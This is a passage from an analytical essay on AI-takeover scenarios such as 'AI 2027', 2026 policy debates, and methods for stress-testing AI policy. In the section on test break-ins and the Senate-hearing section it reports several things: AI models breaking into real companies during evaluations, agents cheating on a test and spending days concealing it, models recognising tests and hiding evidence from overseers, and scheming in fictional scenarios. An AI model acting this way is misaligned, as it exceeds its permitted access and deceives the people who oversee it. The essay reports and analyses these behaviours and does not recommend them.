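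This supports the premise that companies tend to carry on when the evidence is inconclusive. But OpenAI made the opposite decision on 28 September 2026, when it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Neither decision involved a government committee or a model as capable as Agent-4.

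The evidence that competition can weaken precautions is firmer. Rodriguez points out that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. The company wrote the rule down before any crisis, which makes it better evidence than a guess about how executives would behave in one.

A standing rule could replace a vote like the one over Agent-4, but someone still has to judge when it applies. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

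Governments have so far shown less interest in slowing down than the companies have. When Amodei called on the industry to do so in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

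Trump's answer resembles that of the fictional President, who turns down a treaty because he is winning. In the story, though, OpenBrain's leaders oppose a pause and China's leader proposes one, the reverse of what happened. This isn't strong evidence against the story, because the two Chinese leaders were in different positions. The fictional one is frightened by his own researchers and about to lose, while Xi was responding to an American executive who, as Qian notes, wants democracies to keep the largest lead they can.

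The companies also support measures that stop short of a halt. Amodei still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't say whether he would want a pause that included everyone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI instead proposed, on the same day, limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, which they would raise as safety methods improve. Their proposal resembles the capability ceiling in Plan A but lacks the plan's inspections.

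Lifland thinks all of this is far from enough, because he expects safe superintelligence to take many years of extra work. The American lead over China is too short for that, so he thinks an international agreement will probably be necessary. Amodei seems to think that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. As with Aschenbrenner, the dispute is about how hard alignment is, and nothing that happened in 2026 settled it.

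### Break-ins during tests

The most alarming events of 2026 fit none of the four hooks well. According to KTVU, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations, which the company did not name. Anthropic found the cases by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs.

Other companies had similar trouble. KTVU reports that an OpenAI model broke into the start-up Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. One of Meta's models hacked a company after a misconfiguration in a cybersecurity test gave it access to the internet. In May, during a test of its hacking abilities, Google's Gemini got into three companies by guessing or finding passwords. Google disclosed this only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

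Neither a limit on new training runs nor a pause in development would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, because the models already existed and would have remained available for the same tests. Nobody had stolen the models, and while competition may have made companies careless, a company can misconfigure a test even without a race. Better isolation of test systems, independent checks on that isolation and prompt disclosure of incidents would have been more useful.

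The incidents also look different from Agent-4's scheming. The Meta and Google models broke into real companies during tests of their cybersecurity skills. If they were only pursuing the tasks they had been given, their behavior is close to what Barak calls bounded misalignment. But these incidents are only weak evidence that scheming is rare, because a model that schemed well would be less likely to appear on a list of known incidents.

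Gatlen's objection to the plot of *AI 2027* looks stronger after these events. He expected weaker models to fail visibly before a stronger one posed a serious threat. These failures were visible, though they were break-ins rather than the escapes he had in mind. Amodei cited the Hugging Face break-in in his September argument for slowing down.

### The forecasters' changing dates

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts repeatedly in 2026, mostly towards earlier dates.

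| Date | Revision |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Measured progress at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, later corrected to about 75% |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates move slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown |

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) made the first revision in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They calculated that at 65% of the predicted pace, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, whereas the story fits it into 2027. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their dates earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. They define an automated coder as an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers.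 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed the method more than the result in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by extrapolating from how much AI speeds up programmers.

METR's findings at Anthropic prompted the November revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI progress is now about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, which they put five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The story's multiplier of 1.5 for early 2026 covers only algorithms, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If algorithms supply half of all progress, as the story assumes, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires algorithms to improve about 2.4 times as fast. The story's multiplier reaches three with Agent-2 in early 2027.

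In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warns against both plans that work only if everything happens in 2027 and plans that assume there will be more time.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a more fundamental objection, that such forecasts rely on tidy benchmark tasks. OpenAI and Google have released data on how AI performs in their own work, where tasks are messier. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less of this kind, and METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies only to well-specified tasks. Both findings could therefore be right. AI might keep getting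 better at problems with checkable answers while companies still need people for much of their research, which would delay full automation.

In the November forecast, AI research is automated even longer before Plan A's negotiations with China, which begin only in 2029. Lifland now wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a deal like Plan A or Plan S. If China still seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the American lead allowed.

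## What did readers and officials take from these stories?

Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027* within two months of its publication. In May 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast and published the transcript as *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Vance was Douthat's guest later that month and told him, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Vance didn't give the title, but Axios also reports that he read *AI 2027*.

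Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, given the arms race Vance had already described. Vance said he didn't know. He said part of the difficulty was that China might not pause too, which could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

One critic of *AI 2027* took this answer as proof that the scenario had failed, and argued that a thriller about China was the wrong way to get officials to consider a pause. In the story, Chinese AI is always misaligned and only American AI becomes safe, so a reader can easily conclude that safety and American victory are the same goal. The critic thinks officials who must choose between pausing and beating China will never choose to pause.

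A defender replied that Washington has treated new technologies as a contest with China for more than a decade, so Vance did not need a scenario to make him think of that contest. The defender found it surprising that a vice president considered a pause at all and asked a sensible question about it.

Vance's earlier statements slightly support the view that *AI 2027* influenced him. In February 2025, two months before it appeared, he told an AI summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". By May, when asked a hypothetical about AI escaping control, he was at least unsure. But people naturally answer such a question differently from how they write a speech to foreign governments, and Vance didn't say that the scenario had changed his mind.

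Vance later told the radio host Glenn Beck that keeping America ahead of China in AI is critical, according to Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'*. But Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reports his unease about some uses of AI and about treating AI as a person. That unease may come more from his religion than from any forecast. According to the Washington Examiner's *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* (2026), he had also told Douthat that the Catholic Church could offer moral guidance on AI but Washington could not.

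Another White House reader, the senior policy adviser Sriram Krishnan, cared mostly about the date. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes Krishnan's anger when Kokotajlo moved his forecast back. Marcus had called the scenario a work of fiction. The AI Futures Project published a post in January 2026 to correct misunderstandings about its changed forecasts, and has since moved its dates forward again. The year in the title helped people remember the scenario, but it also made a revised estimate look like a failed prediction.

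### Why a narrow lead supports opposite policies

Vance's question about China matters because a narrow lead gives a country reason both to race and to seek a treaty. A country that is two months ahead will lose first place if it stops alone. But it can't be sure of winning if it continues, so it has something to gain from an agreement that both sides stop.

In a calculation with invented numbers, pausing is better for the United States than racing only if China is likely enough to pause too. An AI takeover counts as a harm of 100, and an American victory without a takeover counts as zero. If the United States races, it either wins or loses control to its AI. If both countries pause, the risk of takeover falls by 60%. If only the United States pauses, China runs the same risk that America would have run, and dominates the world if it avoids a takeover.

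| Takeover risk in a race | Harm if China dominates | Chance of China pausing needed to justify a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 25% |
| 50% | 100 | 63% |
| 10% | 20 | 75% |
| 10% | 100 | 94% |

The lead can be the same in every row. Someone who expects a takeover and could live with Chinese dominance will accept a fairly unreliable partner. Someone who thinks a takeover is unlikely and Chinese dominance is as bad as extinction needs to be nearly certain that the partner is reliable. Vance's talk of enslavement suggests that his view of Chinese dominance is closer to the second person's.

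*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators disagreed about whether China would pause if America did. Senator Joni Ernst said it would not. Senator Gary Peters described policymakers as caught "between a rock and a hard place". Senator Ruben Gallego doubted Ernst's claim and asked why a government that severely restricts the internet and social media would let rogue AI agents loose in its own economy.

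Others weigh the danger from China against the danger from AI. RTTNews' *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026) reports that Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, told the council in October that misaligned AI could eventually be a greater threat than China's AI ambitions. He said the United States might be building its own adversary. In Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi tells a House committee on China that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people know it is safe.

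*AI 2027* can lead a reader to favour a pause, because Agent-4 makes a takeover seem more likely, or to favour racing, because the theft of Agent-2 makes China seem less trustworthy. China does offer a treaty in the race ending, but only after months of espionage and military threats, and a reader may well remember the espionage better than the offer.

A third reader took a different policy from the story, calling *AI 2027* an advocacy document because it has a good ending behind a green button and a bad one behind a red button. In the good ending, the White House concentrates compute in one company and brings in outside experts, so an official could reasonably take both steps as advice. But officials who followed that advice would be copying a government that Kokotajlo has described as incompetent and under the influence of corporate lobbyists.

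### What Kokotajlo told the Senate

Kokotajlo spoke on 30 September 2026 at the same hearing as the senators who argued about China. In his oral statement, published afterwards in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he did not name *AI 2027* or Plan A, or mention China or the theft of weights. He described a race between Anthropic and OpenAI.

His main concern was the automation of AI research. He said people at an AI company would become like a board of directors whose staff are all AIs, and would depend on AI-written explanations to know what was going on. Misalignment would also become harder to notice, because AIs increasingly recognise tests, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are getting good enough at hacking to hide evidence of their actions.

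He recommended much more transparency. OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents with rogue agents, and had given it six days on the premises. He also wanted the leading companies to use a smaller share of their compute for AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half their compute for this, and suggested 10% as an example. By the formula Tadepalli uses, cutting research compute to a fifth would roughly halve the pace of progress if research labour stayed the same. The effect would be larger if the cut also left fewer chips for the AIs that do the research.

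This documents access to lawmakers but doesn't show that the scenarios influenced them. The July break-in at Hugging Face was also a more obvious cause of the hearing than any scenario. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had been cheating on the test and spent days trying to conceal it.

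The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, proposed making developers pay for the damage their systems cause. The AI Futures Project had dismissed liability as an answer to the crisis in *AI 2027*, but liability suits a case like Hugging Face much better, because the victim survives and can sue. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for cases where AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

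One exchange came close to the plot of *AI 2027*. Gallego asked how far AI was from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly interpret, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, answered "Minus 12 months." He was referring to an OpenAI model that reasoned partly in non-English text that researchers couldn't fully understand. This is a milder problem than neuralese because the model still reasoned in text, but it concerns the design choice that Alexander had hoped the story would make people notice. Liu does not attribute Gallego's question to any particular source.

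### How the press received Plan A

Journalists mostly doubted that Plan A was politically feasible. A columnist at the news site Semafor wrote that it reads "a bit like a fairy tale" in which world leaders put aside self-interest. Axios listed a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China among the obstacles. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is good to recommend what would actually help, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

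The fairy-tale criticism is fair if the plan is read as a forecast, and the authors largely agree, giving the plan a 3–15% chance of happening. The criticism is less relevant to whether the plan would work if governments tried it. Krishnan had made roughly the opposite mistake with *AI 2027*, treating a forecast with wide uncertainty as a commitment.

Semafor's columnist also noticed how much economic growth Plan A allows, and wondered whether hope might win more support for AI safety than fear had. Kokotajlo replied that the team aimed for careful analysis rather than persuasion and would probably annoy many people with clumsy framing. He hoped more politically skilled people would build something more compelling from the work. That answer is a little too modest, because the team adjusted the text for readers in Washington. On a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security,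 Kokotajlo called the scenario a vehicle for the team's policy recommendations.

Lawfare host Kevin Frazier, a law professor, was more interested in the method. He said he would assign Plan A to his students and ask them to test their own policy ideas by writing out how each would unfold, an exercise that doesn't require them to agree with the plan.

Kokotajlo also told Frazier that he was encouraged by a petition from 1,000 AI company employees who wanted governments to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate this internationally. OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed it. The petition and the July break-ins both came after Plan A, so the timing alone doesn't show that the plan prompted the petition.

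### Resemblance to the bills in Congress

Two proposals in Congress contain measures that also appear in the scenarios. One is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the act would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain warning traits, and pause advanced AI development. Of the AI Futures Project's options, the act looks most like Plan S, but Plan S depends on an agreement with China, which a national law does not include.

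The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in the newsletter Transformer. The limit resembles the rising ceiling in Plan A, again without China. Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, after superintelligence arrives in both endings of *AI 2027*. The draft would also make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause, which is closer to Hawley's approach than to Kokotajlo's.

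These similarities are poor evidence that the scenarios shaped either proposal. Legislators who want to slow AI have few tools, and people who write bills and scenarios have watched the same events. Semafor reported, before the Sanders bill appeared, that Sanders was planning an expert briefing because of the recent security incidents. A citation in a bill's findings, or a staff member's account of how it was drafted, would be much better evidence of influence.

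### Why a detailed story can seem too likely

A long scenario may also change what readers think is probable, whatever policy lesson they draw from it. Each added event makes the whole story less likely to come true, but can make it more convincing. This can lead people to rate a combination of events as more likely than one of those events alone, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

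Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that China steals an advanced model, a 50% chance that the theft then leads to a close race, a 60% chance that officials in such a race keep using a suspect AI, and a 50% chance that this AI takes over. The whole sequence has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 6%. If the same person puts the chance of takeover by any route at 20%, the other 14 percentage points come from takeovers that happen some other way. The detailed story is less likely than takeover in general, but it is easy to think it likelier because it explains how the takeover happens.

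Experts are prone to this too. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe questioning professional forecasters at a 1982 conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second can't be more likely than the first, but the average estimates were 0.14% for the first and 0.47% for the second. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, much as the theft of Agent-2 gives readers a reason for haste.

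People also use a related shortcut, which Kahneman and Tversky called the simulation heuristic: they judge how likely something is by how easily they can imagine it happening. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested the effect of imagining in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985) by asking students to picture themselves with an illness. Students thought they were more likely to catch it after imagining familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and less likely after trying to imagine symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver.

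If AI scenarios have the same effect, readers will overrate theft and committee votes and underrate a gradual loss of influence, even when a text describes both. But the students were judging their own health after a short exercise, so we can only guess how large any such effect would be on readers of a long scenario.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, stressed its present harms or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which still worried them more.

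The experiments used headlines, not *AI 2027*, *Situational Awareness* or Plan A. A headline has no plot, so the result can't show whether a story about Chinese spies makes people want a pause or a faster race. Researchers might be able to settle the argument about Vance by giving one group *AI 2027* as published, another a version with no Chinese project, and a third something unrelated. They would then ask all three groups how likely a takeover is, whether China would honour a pause, and what the government should do.

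### Could a race story bring about the race?

Critics worry that stories of an AI race could be self-fulfilling, and Deogin's objection to Aschenbrenner is one version of this worry. If American officials read that China will race whatever America does, they may speed up, and Chinese officials will then have good evidence that America is racing.

The invented numbers above show how this could happen even if everyone is rational. Suppose a pause makes sense for each government only if the other has at least a 63% chance of pausing. If each puts that chance at 70%, both pause. If a persuasive story lowers both estimates to 55%, both race, and each will believe its pessimism was proved right. The same story would change nothing if both estimates had started at 20%.

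*AI 2027* denies seeking such an effect. That answers a charge about motives, but a forecast can affect its readers whatever its author wanted. A better defence is that the rivalry came before the story, as it did with Aschenbrenner's essay, so both governments' estimates may already have been low.

A forecast can also make itself less likely to come true, because someone who has read about the Oversight Committee may recognise a similar decision and make a better one. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that people who expect to muddle through should work out what that would look like, and offered *AI 2027* as a possible answer. Nobody can discuss how to avoid a race without describing one, so writers have to decide how much of the story to give the rival.

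Kokotajlo now favours regulating American companies first, and has said he may regret the choice to have almost nothing important happen in Plan A before the deal with China. He expects China hawks to insist that America can't regulate its companies until China does the same. Four weeks after publishing Plan A, his colleagues at the AI Futures Project posted tentative proposals for regulating AI within the United States. If America slowed its own companies first, Chinese leaders would have better evidence than a story that it would keep its side of a deal.

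## How can a policy drawn from one story be tested against other dangers?

An official who wants a limit on compute after reading *AI 2027* has considered that policy against only one danger, a scheming model that a company rushes to train in an enormous datacentre. To judge how the limit would affect the risk of AI takeover in general, the official could list the ways people might lose control, estimate the limit's effect on each, note any harm it might cause, and repeat the estimates under different assumptions.

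Analysts should list the dangers before choosing a policy, because someone who has already chosen one may think mostly of dangers it would address. Existing lists are a useful start. A post by Convergence Analysis, an organisation that studies AI strategy, describes a common way of sorting the dangers into malicious use, an AI race, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AI. *AI National Security Scenarios* includes the gradual displacement of people from decision-making and tyranny by a single actor who controls AI. Some entries on such lists are not takeovers, but Convergence Analysis advises keeping the lesser disasters. For example, misinformation could weaken a society's response to something worse, and a limited accident could serve as a warning.

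For the second step, the official needs two estimates for each route, one with the policy and one without it. The usual forecast gives only one probability, and Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Four routes make up the whole risk of AI takeover, and one point is 1% of that risk.

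| Route | Share of total risk | Cut from a compute ceiling | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming model from a giant training run | 50% | 60% | 30 |
| Gradual loss of human influence | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| Escaped or released copies | 20% | 30% | 6 |
| Efficient algorithm on modest hardware | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| All four | 100% | | 38 |

Across the whole set, the ceiling cuts the risk by 38%, which is a very good result for one policy but less than the 60% a reader would expect from the featured story alone.

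Even 38% may be too high, because the sum assumes that a world saved from one route is safe from the others. If a third of the worlds that escape the scheming model later lose control in some other way, 10 of the 30 points must be subtracted, and the total falls to 28%. Risk also accumulates over time. Convergence Analysis calculates that a risk of 1% a year adds up to about 63% over a century, so a policy that only keeps the annual risk low may delay a catastrophe without preventing it.

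The next step is to check whether the policy could itself cause harm. A ceiling needs somebody to license chips and decide who may use them, and those people could use that control to seize power. Suppose this fifth route starts at 10 points, on top of the original 100, and that a permanent dictatorship would be as bad as an AI takeover. The ceiling removes 38 points from the other routes, so its benefit disappears if it also adds 38 points to this one, making a seizure of power 4.8 times as likely. If this route had started at 20 points, making a seizure 2.9 times as likely would be enough to cancel the benefit.

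The question is easier to judge in ordinary probabilities. If the four original routes add up to a 20% chance of takeover, 38 points equal 7.6 percentage points. The official must then ask whether the ceiling could raise the chance of a seizure of power from 2% to 9.6%. The answer depends heavily on the ceiling's design. A ceiling that two rival governments enforce by inspecting each other is much less likely to raise the chance that far than one under which a government gives a single company half the world's AI chips, as the President does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

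The last step is to change the assumptions. In the table below, the ceiling is assumed to add 20 points of risk from a seizure of power. The table compares the ceiling with a weaker but broader policy that cuts the risk from each of the four original routes by 15% and doesn't affect the fifth.

| Assumptions | Ceiling, four routes only | Ceiling, with added seizure risk | Broad policy |
|---|---|---|---|
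| As in the first table | 38 | 18 | 15 |
| Giant runs are 20% of the risk and modest hardware is 40% | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Ceiling cuts the giant-run route by 30%, not 60% | 23 | 3 | 15 |
| Both changes | 14 | −6 | 15 |

The ceiling wins by three points if the original assumptions are right and loses by as much as 21 if they are wrong, so a cautious official would choose the broad policy. But if better safeguards reduced the added seizure risk from 20 points to five, the ceiling would score 33, 15, 18 and 9, and would lose only in the last row. The official would therefore learn more from studying who controls the licences than from refining the story about the scheming model.

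The last row also shows why changing one assumption at a time isn't enough, since the ceiling becomes harmful only when both change. Convergence Analysis describes a study of EU competition law in which five uncertain factors gave 486 combinations, too many to work through by hand, so the researchers considered the factors separately. Another team listed 14 factors, which gave more than 15 million combinations.

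### Searching for the futures in which a policy fails

Robust decision making (RDM), a method developed at RAND, uses a computer model to test each policy against hundreds or thousands of plausible futures. The people involved first agree on their goals, the available policies and the main uncertainties, but they don't have to agree on how likely each future is. After the model runs, statistical tools identify the conditions that the failures have in common. Analysts revise the policy to deal with those conditions and run the model again. They look for a policy that does acceptably across a wide range of futures, even if another would do better in the most likely one.

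*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this kind of testing with the board game Othello. A player who plans a whole game around the opponent's most likely moves has to improvise as soon as the opponent does something else. The player can instead test general strategies on a huge number of games. Turning over as many pieces as possible at every move does terribly. Keeping many moves open does fairly well but tends to fail in the endgame, so the player adopts it and prepares another strategy for when the endgame approaches.

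Planners call such a warning a signpost. Sarma and colleagues suggest two for AI: systems that complete several-week software projects on their own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume a long wait for AGI. But as the LessWrong proposal acknowledges, if companies and governments keep their progress secret, a signpost may become visible only when it is already time to act.

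The main difference between the two methods is that scenario scrutiny requires one plausible story in which a policy works, while RDM is used to find the conditions under which the policy fails. Writing a story is better for finding missing steps. It revealed that inspection devices were missing from the draft of Plan A, a gap that could easily have gone unnoticed in a computer model with a single number for "quality of inspection". RDM is better for finding where a policy depends on an assumption that every scene shares, such as that dangerous AI needs a great many chips. The two methods would work well together, since the steps in the story could be varied in the model.

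Neither method can test a policy against a danger that nobody has included. An RDM study can run a policy through 10,000 futures and still miss gradual disempowerment if its model has no variable for how much governments depend on their citizens.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes robust decision making (RDM) as widely used in climate and disaster planning, but finds its suitability for frontier AI "largely untested". The LessWrong proposal's author knows of nobody doing this kind of modelling for AI governance.

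Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies the ideas behind RDM to AI governance. The paper doesn't run a model or compare policies across simulated futures, so it has no results on whether a compute ceiling, a treaty or any other policy is robust. Its main finding comes from reading AI companies' safety policies. These contain clear internal triggers, such as a dangerous capability that requires stronger safeguards, but they concentrate on prevention and contain little about how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself, which leaves everyone unsure how serious the situation is.

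Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to close this gap. A public authority would publish a set of crises, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating how they would respond and what would trigger the response. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts among the plans. Companies might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Mengesha supports the idea with experiments on climate cooperation, in which people contributed too little to prevent a disaster when they were unsure where the danger point was.

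The registry could supply evidence of how the main actors intend to respond, which every test of a policy lacks. It would still depend on who chose the crises. Mengesha warns that companies might try to keep awkward scenarios off the list, file plans they didn't intend to follow, or treat filing a plan as sufficient preparation. The LessWrong proposal raises a similar concern about shared computer models. If several think tanks adapted the same one, they would probably all miss the same dangers.

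Strategists can also look for a policy that holds up across many scenarios without running simulations. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) urge the United States to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes and to keep its long-term options open. They present this as an alternative to winning the race or restricting the pace of progress. But someone who thinks fast progress is the main danger would want the comparison to include a slowdown, so even a strategy meant for every future can start from a disputed choice about which policies to consider.

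### What people did in 43 games

Computer models rely on assumptions about how governments and companies behave, and games are one way to examine those assumptions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024.

Players usually form four teams, two for governments and two for technology companies. Each turn, every team divides its research effort among AI projects and chooses up to two policy actions, which it can describe in its own words and may keep secret. The teams commit to their choices without knowing the others' choices. A facilitator then decides what happens, using the teams' budgets and their scores for military, cyber and diplomatic power. The most advanced projects lead to "radically transformative AI", which would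 change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A dice roll usually helps decide whether that AI is safe.

Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. Companies raced each other and stressed safety to governments, but often neglected it internally. Several teams often reached transformative AI on the same final turn, and a team falling behind sometimes attacked the leader. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and when they did, someone often broke the agreement.

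No team ever delayed deploying transformative AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game and many players already knew about AI risk. This gives some support to the race ending of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and colleagues, who wrote that scenario, ran exercises of their own but did not publish the outcomes. Games in which the players paused before reaching transformative AI frequently went better, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that such caution is perhaps less realistic.

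The games are also relevant to the compute ceiling. In about a third of the most recent ones, competition for chips led China to invade Taiwan and take over its chip factories. Disrupting the supply of chips slowed AI but didn't stop it, and it made the world less stable. The official in the worked example should therefore add war to the list of harms that a fight over compute could cause.

The rules explain part of these results. The designers set out to portray a race between governments and companies, so the race is not an independent finding. Theft is common partly because each team has a cyber score that it can use to steal. After a treaty, the facilitator may ask each team privately whether it wants to comply or defect, which encourages cheating. The facilitators also judge how much safety work is enough, so the better results after a pause partly reflect their own view that time helps.

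A game with four powerful teams is a poor way to study gradual loss of influence. Ordinary workers and voters don't have a team, so they can lose their bargaining power without any player having a reason to object. Early versions included weaker actors, but the designers found that these had few options and rarely affected the outcome. Their weakness may well be realistic, but without them the game leaves out the people who would lose influence.

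The evidence for the findings also has limits. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and co-wrote the study. They completed a standard record for only 17 of the 43 sessions and relied heavily on memory for the rest. Players came largely from groups already interested in AI, and five sessions took place at Effective Altruism conferences. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these biases and would like other teams to run their own games.

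Players also often rejected as implausible a future in which a single company grows rich enough to control what happens next. The facilitators suspect that the players failed to imagine it. In the worked example, a panel of similar people might therefore give the seizure of power too small a share of the risk.

Changing a game's opening scenario can change the remedies it produces. One of RAND's *Day After AGI* exercises was about AI that helps people make dangerous viruses. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) drew on it to propose better biological surveillance, monitoring of how the technology spreads, and stronger intelligence and counterintelligence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, whose players had been racing, stress international agreements. Both sets of proposals may be sensible, but each addresses the problem that the game's designers set.

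### Rewriting a story after a law passes

Language models can produce many more stories than a panel of players can. Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, had GPT-4 write short stories about harm from AI in the media and then rewrite each one as if Article 50 of the EU AI Act were in force. Article 50 requires companies to be open about their use of AI. In the study, 234 people rated the original and rewritten stories. They thought the law helped with harm to jobs and well-being but did little for social cohesion or security.

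An early trial from that study is a good argument for listing dangers first. When Barnett and colleagues asked GPT-4 for stories about harm to well-being in general, it wrote about mental harm nine times out of ten and never about physical harm. They got a wider range only by naming each harm, using a list that two of them had earlier helped compile from stories by many people.

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues extended the method from one law to billions of possible packages of measures in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026). They chose three harms: political manipulation, unemployment and sensational news. Members of the public had suggested measures against each, such as having news publishers disclose their use of AI. A language model rewrote the stories as if a particular package were in force, and a model tuned to match human ratings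 scored how severe and widespread the harm remained. A search program kept the best packages, combined them and repeated the process.

The program gave each package a score of

*F* = α*M* − β*C* + γ*D*

where *M* is the reduction in harm, *C* is the cost and *D* is public support. The weights α, β and γ express how much each of these matters to whoever is choosing.

| What counted | Average number of measures | Average fall in severity, on a scale of 1 to 5 |
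|---|---|---|
| Harm only | 11 | 1.76 |
| Harm and cost equally | 3 | 1.67 |
| Harm, cost and support equally | 1 | 1.28 |

Three affordable measures did almost as well as 11. A few measures may provide most of the benefit, or the model may write a happier story whenever it is told that some law exists. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

The program also searched for packages that address all three harms at once. When the harms were weighted equally, nearly three-quarters of the measures it chose came from the list for political manipulation, and only two came from the list for unemployment. A package with the best average can therefore neglect one of the dangers, which is a reason to keep the separate rows in the worked example as well as the total of 38.

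None of the three harms is an AI takeover, so these results don't show whether a compute ceiling would prevent one. Researchers could adapt the method by having a model rewrite stories about theft, escape and gradual disempowerment under the same treaty, which would quickly produce a broad set of objections for people to examine. But the researchers would still choose the dangers and the measures, and the model's output would determine whether the treaty worked in each story. In the 2026 study, the researchers also estimated the costs themselves. They say they measured how harmful people would think a story was, not how much harm a law would prevent.

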